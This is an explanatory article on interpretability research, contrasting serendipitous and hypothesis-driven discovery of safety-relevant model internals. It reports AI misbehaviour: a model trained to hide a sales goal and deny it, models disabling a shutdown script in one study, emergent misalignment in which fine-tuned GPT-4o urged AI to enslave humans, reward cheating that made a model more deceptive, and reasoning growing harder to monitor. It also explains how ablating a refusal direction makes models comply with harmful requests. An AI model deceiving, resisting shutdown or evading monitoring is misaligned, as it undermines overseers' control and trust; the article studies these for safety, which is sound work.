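# Serendipity and hypothesis-driven search in finding safety-relevant model internals

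## What is being looked for, and two ways of looking

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, and some of this work serves safety. The numbers inside a language model sometimes contain signs of the things its developers most need to know about, such as a goal that training instilled by mistake or a recognition that the conversation is a test, even when the model's text shows none. Researchers have found such signs while examining a model without a particular target (or while working on something else), and also by choosing a target first, such as deception, and searching for it. Anyone who runs such a search, or has to decide whether to trust its result, needs to know how much that difference matters and how much depends on what the researchers did after the finding.

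### From text to activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the list; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a sum:

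h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything the attention blocks and MLPs have added in layers 1 to ℓ)

Here h_0 is the starting list and h_ℓ is the list at layer ℓ. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one piece of text.

A list of d numbers also marks a point in a space with d dimensions. A direction is a line in this space along which some property appears to vary. For example, activations for false statements might lie further along it than activations for true ones. Researchers measure how far along the direction an activation lies by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. According to the linear representation hypothesis, this measurement tracks how strongly a concept is present, and adding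 more of the direction to the activation pushes the model's behaviour toward the concept. Barez and colleagues likewise require a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. So "this direction represents falsehood" is a stronger claim than "these numbers differ between true and false statements", since the numbers could differ because the false statements in the sample happened to be shorter.

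Single neurons would be simpler to study, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, superposition, is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Superposition and the linear hypothesis are both still hypotheses. Barez and colleagues count successful probes and steering as support for a weak version of the linear hypothesis, on which some concepts have directions, and they list many counterexamples to the strong version, on which all concepts do. A direction that meets both requirements need not be the only one. If a researcher finds a direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, other structures in the model may do the same job. A search for directions that turns up nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there.

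### An example, and the tools for studying it

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a model to hold a hidden goal. When the developer's instructions identify the user as an enterprise customer, the model answers questions about computer chips by steering the customer toward renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. The model denies having this goal if the customer asks. A model without the goal can truthfully give the same denial, in which case a reader can't tell the lie from the honest answer using the two transcripts alone.

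Hollinsworth and colleagues set aside the question of intent and define a "knowing falsehood" as a statement that the model believes to be false. They count the model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once the researchers remove whatever pressure was pushing the other way, or if the model did well on training data that it could not have done well on without absorbing it. The Bird Labs denial counts as a knowing falsehood because the Bird Labs goal meets the third test. "Belief" here is shorthand for these tests and implies nothing about an inner life. Oddly, a knowing falsehood can therefore be true, if the model has its facts wrong.

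A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property. To build one for this case, a researcher collects answers labelled honest or false, runs the model on them, and trains the classifier on the resulting activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation itself shows whether the answer is false. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can find only properties that someone has already defined well enough to label, and that it may detect activations that correlate with the property but play no part in producing the answer.

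A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that needs no labels and represents each activation using a few latents from a large learned dictionary. Each latent has its own direction, and researchers often interpret it as a concept, which they name after the texts that activate it most. An SAE might contain a latent that is active on the Bird Labs denial and on other passages about concealment, but it may well not. Sharkey and colleagues observe that, more often than not, no small set of latents matches the concept a user wants.

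Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. If subtracting a supposed falsehood direction turned the denial into an admission, the direction would have some influence on the answer. Ablation deletes a component or a direction, often by setting it to zero, to see what stops working. Both provide causal evidence, which a probe does not, but Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another.

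A verbalizer is a model trained to turn another model's activations into ordinary text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two kinds. An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation. A natural language autoencoder describes the activation without being asked a question, and a companion network tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Either kind might produce a sentence about hiding a commercial preference when given an activation from the Bird Labs denial.

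Such a sentence would be only a lead, as a case from Anthropic shows. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbalizer's text for this transcript referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at any earlier token. The researchers therefore took the references as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A second method, which estimates how much each latent contributes to an output, supported the more mundane explanation that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that answer.

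### Serendipity, exploring and confirming

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a letter of 28 January 1754. He took it from a Persian fairy tale, *The Three Princes of Serendip*, whose heroes made discoveries "by accidents and sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". In popular use the word now mostly means a lucky accident, but in research sagacity matters at least as much as luck. A strange pattern in a model's activations becomes a finding only if somebody who sees it knows enough to understand why it is strange.

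In *Serendipity: Accidental Discoveries in Science* (1989), the chemist Royston Roberts distinguished true serendipity, the accidental discovery of something nobody was seeking, from pseudoserendipity, the accidental discovery of a way to reach an end somebody already had in view. Roy Plunkett discovered Teflon by true serendipity when a white solid formed in a pressure bottle while he was trying to make a refrigerant. Charles Goodyear's discovery was pseudoserendipity, because he had wanted a more durable rubber for years before he dropped a mixture of rubber and sulfur on a hot surface in 1839. In interpretability, it would be true serendipity if a researcher studying how a model does arithmetic noticed a latent that is active whenever the model conceals something. A researcher who already wanted a lie detector and found a good one through a bug in the code would be an example of pseudoserendipity.

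Deliberately looking through a model without a named target gives accidents more chances to happen, but it is not itself an accident of either kind. Statisticians call this sort of looking exploratory analysis, which examines data for patterns that nobody specified beforehand. Confirmatory analysis tests a claim specified in advance and assesses how easily chance alone could have produced the result. John Tukey, who did much to make exploration respectable, described it as an attitude and a flexibility, "NOT a bundle of techniques". In *We need both exploratory and confirmatory*, Tukey (1980) also held that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer, and that important questions can demand very careful planning at the confirmatory stage.

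Tukey warned about cases where one set of data has to both suggest a hypothesis and test it. He called this "uncomfortable science", and the standard illustration is Bode's law, a simple numerical rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. Astronomers tried out formulas until one fitted the planets, so its fit to them was unsurprising, and too few other planets remained to test it on. The same problem arises when a researcher scans ten thousand latents for one that is active on twenty deceptive transcripts, then reports that it picks out deception in those twenty, because the latent was chosen for doing so. Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over astronomers here because they can usually generate more transcripts.

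Not everyone accepts that the line between exploratory and confirmatory analysis is so sharp. *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, argues that graphs and significance tests are both ways of checking a model and belong together. *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests* (2022) goes further, arguing that the same data can sometimes both suggest a hypothesis and validly test it, although circular reasoning spoils some of these tests. That seems right. A test loses its force when the result that supports a hypothesis is also the reason for choosing it, whatever the order of events. But a researcher choosing among thousands of latents is likely to be in that situation, and fresh data are the simplest way to avoid it.

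### Origin and testing

Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches to studying a network. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and then try to determine what each part does. In concept-based work, they start from a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it. This distinction is close to the one between exploratory search, which means examining a model's internals without a named target, and targeted search, which means looking for a state named in advance. Targeted search is a way of arriving at a finding, whereas a confirmatory test comes afterwards and checks, on fresh data, a prediction that the researchers fixed beforehand and that could have failed. Either kind of search may or may not lead to such a test.

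Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case that began with open-ended reading. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The researchers read the verbalizer's output for these transcripts and saw that the model was representing the user as "really" a speaker of the other language, often before the prompt contained any plausible cue. This led them to suspect that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The suspicion could have proved wrong, but they later found such examples in the training data.

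| | Tested on fresh evidence | Not tested on fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploratory origin** | The cause of the language switching, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found in the training data | A latent that researchers named from its most active examples and never tried on others |
| **Targeted origin** | The falsehood probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues, which they tried on hidden-goal denials after training it on a different sort of falsehood | A probe with a score only on examples like those that its makers fitted it to |

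A finding with a lucky or unplanned origin can still be strong, because its origin has no bearing on whether the later test could have failed. For example, whether the malformed examples were in the training data did not depend on how the researchers came to suspect them. But the origin does affect how much testing a finding needs. Someone who looks through thousands of latents will find some impressive coincidences, so before testing, a candidate from a wide exploration is less likely to be right than a single hypothesis with a good reason behind it (statistical corrections for many comparisons address this). Without testing, exploration easily misleads. Sharkey and colleagues recount an experiment in which people assigned dramatically different meanings to the same directions in BERT, an early language model, depending on which collection of text their examples came from.

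Planning a search gives only limited protection against inflated results, because a targeted search usually still involves a fair amount of exploration. Somebody has to choose the layer, the training examples and the wording of the prompts. Hollinsworth and colleagues took their probe readings after asking the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". On the smallest Qwen3.5 model, changing that question moved a probe's AUROC (a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1) by as much as 0.33, though on the models with at least nine billion parameters it moved by at most 0.06. A team that tried several questions and reported the best result would overstate the probe's accuracy, even if it had planned the search.

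The labels can mislead too. A probe built to detect falsehood may have learned something that merely accompanied falsehood in its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examines eight earlier probes, all built by people who knew what they were looking for. It tests them on models playing a character who contradicts the facts, using only questions that the same models answer correctly in their ordinary role. The paper reports failures under role-play as well as spurious correlations.

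### Four measures of error

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe, when they tried it on the Bird Labs denials, caught 94% of the false ones while wrongly flagging 2% of honest answers. Suppose it does equally well on 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a false denial. (The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, for the sake of the arithmetic.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
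| **False denial** | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| **Honest answer** | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 292 | 9,708 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that a detector or search finds, here 94 out of 100, or 94%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Although both rates sound excellent, 198 of the 292 transcripts flagged for the reviewer (68%) are honest.

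That last figure corresponds to the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false. The FDR is easily confused with the false positive rate, but the two can differ greatly because the FDR also depends on how common the real cases are. If half of the 10,000 transcripts contained a false denial, the same probe would flag 4,700 of the false denials and 100 honest answers, so only about 2% of its flags would be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to a search through a model's internals, with candidate latents in place of transcripts and reported findings in place of flags. If few of the candidates are real, a method that seldom errs on any one candidate can still produce a list of findings that are mostly false.

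All three measures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On the Bird Labs denials, the probe's AUROC was 99.7%. Because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, a detector with a middling AUROC can still be useless at the strict thresholds people would use in practice. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the Bird Labs model with users marked as free-tier customers, for whom it behaves like the original model, without the sales pitch. On its denials to these users, the AUROC was 75%, well above chance, but at a 2% false positive rate the recall was also 2%, so the probe flagged these denials no more often than it flagged honest answers. The researchers suggest that this may be the correct result, since the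 model might in some sense "believe" that it has no hidden goal when in the free-tier role.

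## How known findings about model internals were made

Interpretability researchers often say they came across their findings while doing something else. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on choosing research projects, uses "stumbled" for two well-known findings and counts the discovery of unexpected phenomena inside models among the field's real successes. If most findings are made this way, anyone planning a search should leave a lot of room for undirected exploration. But people use "accident" for everything from a bug in the code to a careful experiment with a surprising result, so the word is too vague to be much help in planning.

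Four categories are enough to sort the known cases by origin. In the simplest, researchers found what they were looking for. In the second, they were looking for one thing and found another. The third is open-ended looking, in which they chose a promising place to look, such as a newly trained model, with no particular answer in mind. The fourth is pure accident, which does not depend on what the researchers were trying to learn or where they chose to look, as when someone loads the wrong file and notices something odd in the output.

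The tally includes a case only if the researchers, or people close to the work, have described how the finding happened. A methods section isn't enough, because it presents the steps in an order that makes sense to a reader, and the work may have gone differently.

This section does not count two popular stories as accidental discoveries about model internals. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and were surprised to find that a single unit, the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a review was positive or negative. But they were already testing how well the network's activations served for classifying sentiment, so finding sentiment there was hardly an accident. The second story is about grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the general rule.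 Grokking is usually said to have been discovered because somebody left a training run going far too long. Even if that is true, the accident only revealed a strange training curve, and other researchers learned about the internals later by deliberately analysing such networks.

### Planned searches

The refusal direction is the clearest case of a planned search, although the researchers didn't find it where they first looked. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso wanted to know what happens inside a chat model when it refuses a harmful request, as it has been trained to do. In *Refusal mechanisms* (2023), they gave 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ..." to the model Llama-2-7b-chat. Half ended in something harmful, such as a bomb, and half in something harmless, such as a pie. They then used activation patching, which meant copying activations from the harmful runs into the harmless ones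 to see which would cause a refusal. Copying the outputs of six attention heads was more or less enough. When the researchers also doubled the strength of those outputs, the model refused to explain how to make a teddy bear. But disabling the six heads did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so it must have had other ways of producing a refusal.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) next tried to find the whole "refusal circuit", the set of components that together produce a refusal. They write in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that they found the rough outlines of one but struggled to gain much insight from it. They then tried a different kind of explanation for refusal, hypothesizing that many different harmful requests all activate one feature in the residual stream, and that this feature makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the feature should stop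 refusals, and adding it should cause them.

The calculation is short. The researchers took the average activation on harmful instructions and subtracted the average on harmless ones:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This gives one candidate for each layer, and they picked the best of them on a separate set of harmful instructions. To erase the direction from an activation x, they scaled r to length 1, measured how far x lies along it, and took that much away:

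x_new = x − (x · r) r

On 100 new harmful instructions, erasing the refusal direction from the models' activations at every layer and token made models comply. Adding the direction on 128 harmless instructions made them refuse, even when asked for a list of books about machine learning. The result held across several model families, in models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

The refusal direction counts as a product of hypothesis-driven search, since refusal was the target throughout. But knowing the target did not settle what the direction means or whether it is the only one. Arditi and colleagues say that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no human name. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) divides refusals into 11 groups, including those made on safety grounds, those made because the model lacks an ability and those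 made because the request is too vague. Each group has its own direction. Steering with any of them has much the same effect on how often the model refuses, but ablation shows that refusal involves several components.

Early truthfulness probes also seem to be a product of hypothesis-driven search. Arditi and colleagues cite 2022 work by Burns and others as an example of extracting a direction for a chosen concept, in that case truth. But we can't tell from the method how many other ideas the researchers tried first, so this section contrasts these probes with the accidental findings without including them in the tally.

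### Entity recognition

Obeso also worked on one of the two findings that the DeepMind team describes as a stumble. The team supervised the project but gives only a brief account of it. Javier Ferrando and Obeso were using sparse autoencoders to study hallucination, the tendency of models to make up facts, when they "stumbled across" latents that seemed to be active on a name if and only if the model could recall facts about the person or thing, and others that did the reverse. These latents led them to hypothesise that a model has an internal signal for whether it recognises an entity, which they tested by steering.

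The published version reads quite differently. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, begin with a dataset of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked the models Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about each, and labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between. Then they gave every latent a score, based on its activity at the last token of the name:

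score = (share of known entities on which the latent is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

Swapping the two terms gives the score for a latent that detects unknown entities. A latent might score well on films and badly on cities, so the researchers ranked latents by their lowest score across the four entity types and chose the top one. They also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random text. One of the chosen latents is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

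This procedure is a targeted search with labels, a scoring rule and data set aside for testing, so a reader would probably not guess that it began with a chance observation. Both accounts can be true, because researchers who notice something by chance will naturally go back and look for it systematically.

As the researchers had predicted, the latents for unknown entities were more active, and those for known entities less active, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The researchers also steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity latent raised refusals to nearly 100%, and removing its direction from the model's weights reduced them sharply. Adding the known-entity latent could make the model invent details about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and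 in Llama 3.1 8B.

A later replication supports part of this. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. The best single latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. An ordinary probe scored 0.89, a statistically indistinguishable result, so the SAE was useful for noticing the signal but had no advantage in measuring it. Steering with one latent did not make refusals better match what the model knew. Ablating 200 latents together had a far larger effect than ablating 200 random ones, but Vicentino checked the answers and found that this apparent success came from making the model confabulate. On known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

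The finding only just fits "sought one thing and found another". Ferrando and Obeso were looking for what lies behind hallucination, and the recognition signal, which they had not been looking for, is plausibly part of the answer. Royston Roberts might have called this pseudoserendipity. The work has since become fully targeted. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built a detector for invented names, dates and citations, and ran it on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

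### The "assistant" direction

The DeepMind essay's other example of stumbling onto a finding is a project that Christina Lu led with Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. It began with a vague question, "What is the Assistant?", about the helpful character that a chat model plays by default. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they noticed that the main axis of variation among the characters a model can play seemed to be an "assistant vector", running from characters like the default one to characters unlike it. It was only then that they arrived at questions with measurable answers, such as whether holding a model near the assistant end would make it harder to manipulate.

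For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. They had three models answer the same 240 questions in each role under five versions of its prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. They used another model to remove answers that didn't really play the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get vectors for each role.

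The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors differs most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. In all three models, the first component had roles like evaluator and consultant at one end and roles like bard and leviathan at the other. The roles fell in nearly the same order in each model, with correlations above 0.92. The models' default answers were 3% of the way in from one end of this component, but at least 27% of the way in on each of the next nine.

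The choice of roles partly explains this result. A principal component depends on the data analyzed, and a list with many ghosts and leviathans will tend to produce an axis from the ordinary to the fantastical. But the list doesn't explain why the default character sits so near one end, and a second run with 240 character traits in place of roles gave a similar first component. The later components are much less reliable. Gemma's third component is nearly perpendicular to the third components of the other two models, and Lu and colleagues put question marks after their own labels for it.

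Steering provides the better evidence. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average default activation minus the average of the role vectors, and steered models along it. Steering slightly away from the assistant end made the models more willing to become another character entirely, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Keeping activations within their normal range along the axis reduced harmful and bizarre answers without making the models less capable.

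The DeepMind team thinks that the project might have gone nowhere if Lu and colleagues had tried to set themselves measurable tasks from the start. However, the final definition of the axis is a single subtraction, much like the one that produced the refusal direction, and anyone who suspected that such an axis existed could have tried it on the first day. Lu and colleagues point out in their introduction that earlier work had already found directions for character traits, and that one might therefore suspect the Assistant of having its own. They present the paper as an investigation of that hypothesis. Still, the idea may not have occurred to anyone before the open-ended exploration, and it is easy to underrate that month or two of work once the answer is known.

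The DeepMind essay describes another example of open-ended looking in a deliberately chosen place. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared an ordinary model with a version trained to reason at length, starting by measuring how much the two models' predictions differed at every token. The few large differences clustered at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The ordinary model was decent at backtracking if somebody supplied the "Wait", which suggested that training had taught the model when to backtrack more than how. To test this, they let the ordinary model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to trigger backtracking with a steering vector. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Anthropic's steering against evaluation awareness began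 similarly, when somebody wondered what would happen if a model thought it was in real use.

### Emergent misalignment, by luck and then by search

The finding closest to an accident was about a model's behavior, though it led to a finding about internals. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans.

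Jan Betley and colleagues had originally been studying whether a model can describe habits it acquired in training. In autumn 2024, they had submitted a paper on that question to a conference and were running extra experiments to strengthen it. One came from a backlog of failed experiments. They had wanted to train a model on insecure code and ask whether it knew that its code was insecure, but OpenAI's automatic checks had rejected the training file. Betley removed the examples that looked worst, had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each of the others would look to a layman, and looked for the cutoff that kept the most examples while still getting the file accepted.

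While trying out the resulting model, Betley asked it how aligned it was with human values. The experiment was meant to ask about code, and Betley has no explanation for asking this instead. The model rated itself far lower than the original GPT-4o rated itself. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a colleague, suggested asking for a napalm recipe to check whether the model really was misaligned, but it refused to give one. They then asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and on one try it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

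The team could easily have missed the effect. About 6,000 examples survived the clean-up, and with 2,000 the effect is very weak, so a slightly stricter check at OpenAI might have hidden it. The final wording of the question about three thoughts gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. In the conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment*, the team called the episode "A coincidental discovery". Owain Evans, another author, told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical model that had predicted the result, and that the people in a small survey had not expected it.

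Still, the team found this while looking for something else, so it was not a pure accident. They had deliberately trained a model to write insecure code and were asking it about itself, which put them in a good position to notice other changes in its behavior. They also followed up the unexpected result with controls. In the version published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) compared their models with others trained to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not show the same broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests but misbehaved elsewhere.

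OpenAI then looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then compared the internals of two versions of a model to see what training had changed, a method called model diffing. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 2.1 million latents, which they narrowed down in stages.

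1. They ran GPT-4o, before and after the bad training, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and measured how much the average activity of each latent had changed.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activity had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered with each of these, looking for latents that made the original model misaligned when added and made the misaligned models behave when subtracted. They adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. This left ten.
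4. They worked out what the ten might represent by reading the texts that activate them most.

The strongest of the ten latents ranked tenth. It is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters, and steering with it makes the model sound like a comic-book villain, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them nasty. In their account, training on bad advice strengthens the nasty characters because they make the bad advice more likely, and this also brings out the rest of their behaviour.

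The toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but the researchers had ranked latents using nine of those misaligned models. The results on models not used in the ranking therefore deserve more weight. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples in the training data, the latent's activity rose with as little as 5% bad examples, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

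This search counts as sought and found, because the researchers wanted the cause of a particular behaviour and found a strong candidate. But they had not named a toxic persona in advance, and the early stages were a very large exploration. The behaviour had been discovered by luck a few months earlier, and they used it to decide which of the 2.1 million latents to study. Prompts that bring it out helped them both to rank the latents and to judge the results of steering. When they ranked the latents using only the training examples, the toxic persona latent still came out in the top 100. They don't know, however, how to do the steering stage for a misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

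### Why the tally is uncertain

| How the finding came about | Finding | Who tells the story |
|---|---|---|
| Sought and found | Refusal direction | The researchers |
| Sought and found | Toxic persona latent | The researchers |
| Sought one thing and found another | Entity-recognition latents | Their supervisors |
| Sought one thing and found another | Emergent misalignment (a behaviour) | The researchers |
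| Open-ended looking | Assistant direction | A team at another company |
| Open-ended looking | When reasoning models backtrack | Their supervisors |
| Open-ended looking | Steering against evaluation awareness | A team at another company |
| Open-ended looking | Cause of the language switching in Claude Opus 4.6 | The researchers |
| Pure accident | None | |

Six of these eight findings were not what anyone had set out to find, which gives some support to the claim that findings are made by accident. But in all six cases, the researchers were already examining models closely, in a place where they had reason to expect something interesting.

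Eight cases are very few, and the way they become known distorts the count. Researchers tend to tidy up the order of events in papers. In the main text of their paper, Ferrando and colleagues don't mention stumbling on their finding, and Lu and colleagues open with a hypothesis, whereas the DeepMind team describes a month or two of trying things. Neither paper is dishonest, since readers mostly want to know whether a result is true rather than how it was found. But if the DeepMind team hadn't written its essay, both findings would look like the results of planned searches, and other findings that look planned may have similar histories.

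Relying on origin stories biases the sample the other way, toward accidents. Jan Betley wrote down how the team found emergent misalignment because people kept asking, and they asked because the result was so strange. People rarely ask for the story behind a probe that did what its makers expected, so a rule that admits only cases with an origin story will include too many accidents. The stories also change when they are retold. The DeepMind team calls its account of the entity latents "stylised" and tells the story of the assistant direction second-hand. It uses both to make a point about curiosity, in an essay that supplies four of the eight accounts.

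The most serious gap in the table is that it leaves out the number of attempts behind the successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers get four findings from 100 open-ended explorations and four from ten planned searches. The two approaches would look equally good in the table, although a planned search would be ten times as likely to succeed. Researchers seldom publish explorations or planned searches that fail. The insecure-code experiment itself sat in a backlog of failures for a while and could have stayed there. So the table can show that unplanned findings happen and that some of them hold up, but not how often an hour of unplanned exploration produces one.

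A better-known estimate, from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar and colleagues, is that between 30% and 50% of scientific discoveries are accidental in some sense. It rests partly on observing scientists in their laboratories, which avoids some of the problems with retold stories, and partly on experiments about how people reason when a result surprises them. But "accidental" here means roughly "unexpected", and even a perfectly planned experiment can have an unexpected result. Albert Hofmann, the chemist who discovered the effects of LSD, called his finding both a chance discovery and the outcome of planned experiments.

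By that generous standard, six of the findings in the table, or 75%, were unplanned, which is well above Dunbar's range. This doesn't necessarily mean that interpretability depends on luck more than other sciences do, because a collection of stories that people tell for their strangeness would include a high share of unplanned findings in any field.

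## Exploring a model without a named target

We can't tell from the known findings how often undirected exploration succeeds, so advice on how to do it rests mostly on the experience of people who have done a lot of it. The steps are to choose a setting, choose a tool, look, write down a prediction, and then decide whether to stop. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the most detailed advice and divides projects into focused and exploratory ones. Both kinds use a proxy task, a task on today's models that has a measurable result and stands in for a goal about future models. For instance, researchers who want to be able to uncover hidden goals in future systems might train a model to have one and see whether colleagues can work out what it is. A focused project starts from its proxy task, while in an exploratory project researchers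 follow their curiosity and use a proxy task only at the end, to check what they think they have found.

### Choosing a setting

The team tells explorers to start in a "robustly useful setting", meaning one that looks worth studying from several points of view. One example is real cases of deception by deployed models. Studying them might help people build lie detectors, run better audits or train the deception away, so the work could still be useful if one of these applications failed. Other examples are how reasoning models compute their answers and whether models have anything like goals or beliefs. The team also favours settings that few people have studied, because they still have easy discoveries to make.

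The team does not count toy models, very small language models or models with planted behaviours as robustly useful, because these models are so artificial that a researcher can easily end up studying a quirk that no other model shares. That worry is sensible, but a planted behaviour gives researchers a known answer to check their findings against. Someone exploring an ordinary model may never find out whether they interpreted it correctly.

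Researchers who have a good setting still have to decide what to look for. The DeepMind team had a large collection of transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. Anything the model learned at that stage should appear somewhere in the transcripts, but the team found the work much less productive before it had a goal. It tried two tentative goals, finding weird behaviours and finding signs that the model recognised tests, and found some of each, including what the team describes as frustration ("My trust in reality is fading"). As a compromise, the team often recommends that researchers, especially newer ones, pick a provisional task, explore for a few days, and change the task if they find something better.

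### Trying the cheapest method first

The team advises starting with whatever method is quickest to try, even if it involves no interpretability. Quick methods include rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, writing the first words of its answer to see how it continues, and using simple probes and steering. The team recommends more elaborate methods only when these fail.

A study of shutdown resistance shows how much time this can save. The researchers gave a model maths problems in a computer terminal, where it had to call a command named next_task to get each new one. They told it that calling the command would lead to a shutdown before it had finished. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, and models sometimes disabled it, even when the instructions included "please let us shut you down".

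This looks like self-preservation, and the researchers wanted to know whether there was a more innocent explanation. Tools that read activations would have been expensive on a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they started by reading its reasoning. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused. It had been told both to finish the maths and to allow the shutdown, couldn't do both, and sometimes put the maths first.

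If that was right, removing the conflict should remove the resistance. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and the model then complied every time. They stopped there, without looking at any activations.

The test was a good one because it could easily have counted against confusion as the explanation, if the model had kept disabling the script after the clarification. The result doesn't rule out every alternative, since a model with a weak preference for staying on might also obey a firm enough order. But it does show that the ambiguity mattered, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to avoid shutdown in this setting. The DeepMind team used to think that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous than methods that only use its text. It now thinks rigour comes from trying to prove oneself wrong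 and combining several sources of evidence.

Reading the reasoning works only if the model writes its reasoning down, and newer models do less of this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the steps into words, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the reasoning first still makes sense because it takes so little time, but innocent-looking reasoning is now a weaker reason to stop looking.

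### Tools for looking inside

When the cheap methods run out, an explorer can choose among several tools that read a model's internals.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse autoencoder** | An activation | The few latents active in it, and how strongly |
| **Model diffing** | Two versions of a model, usually with the same text | What differs between their activations, weights or predictions |
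| **Natural language autoencoder** | An activation | A few short passages of ordinary text |
| **Jacobian lens** | An activation | A ranked list of words |
| **Neuron reading** | One neuron, with the texts that activate it | A description of what it responds to and what it adds |

#### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a much longer list z with one entry for each latent, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of h:

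z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

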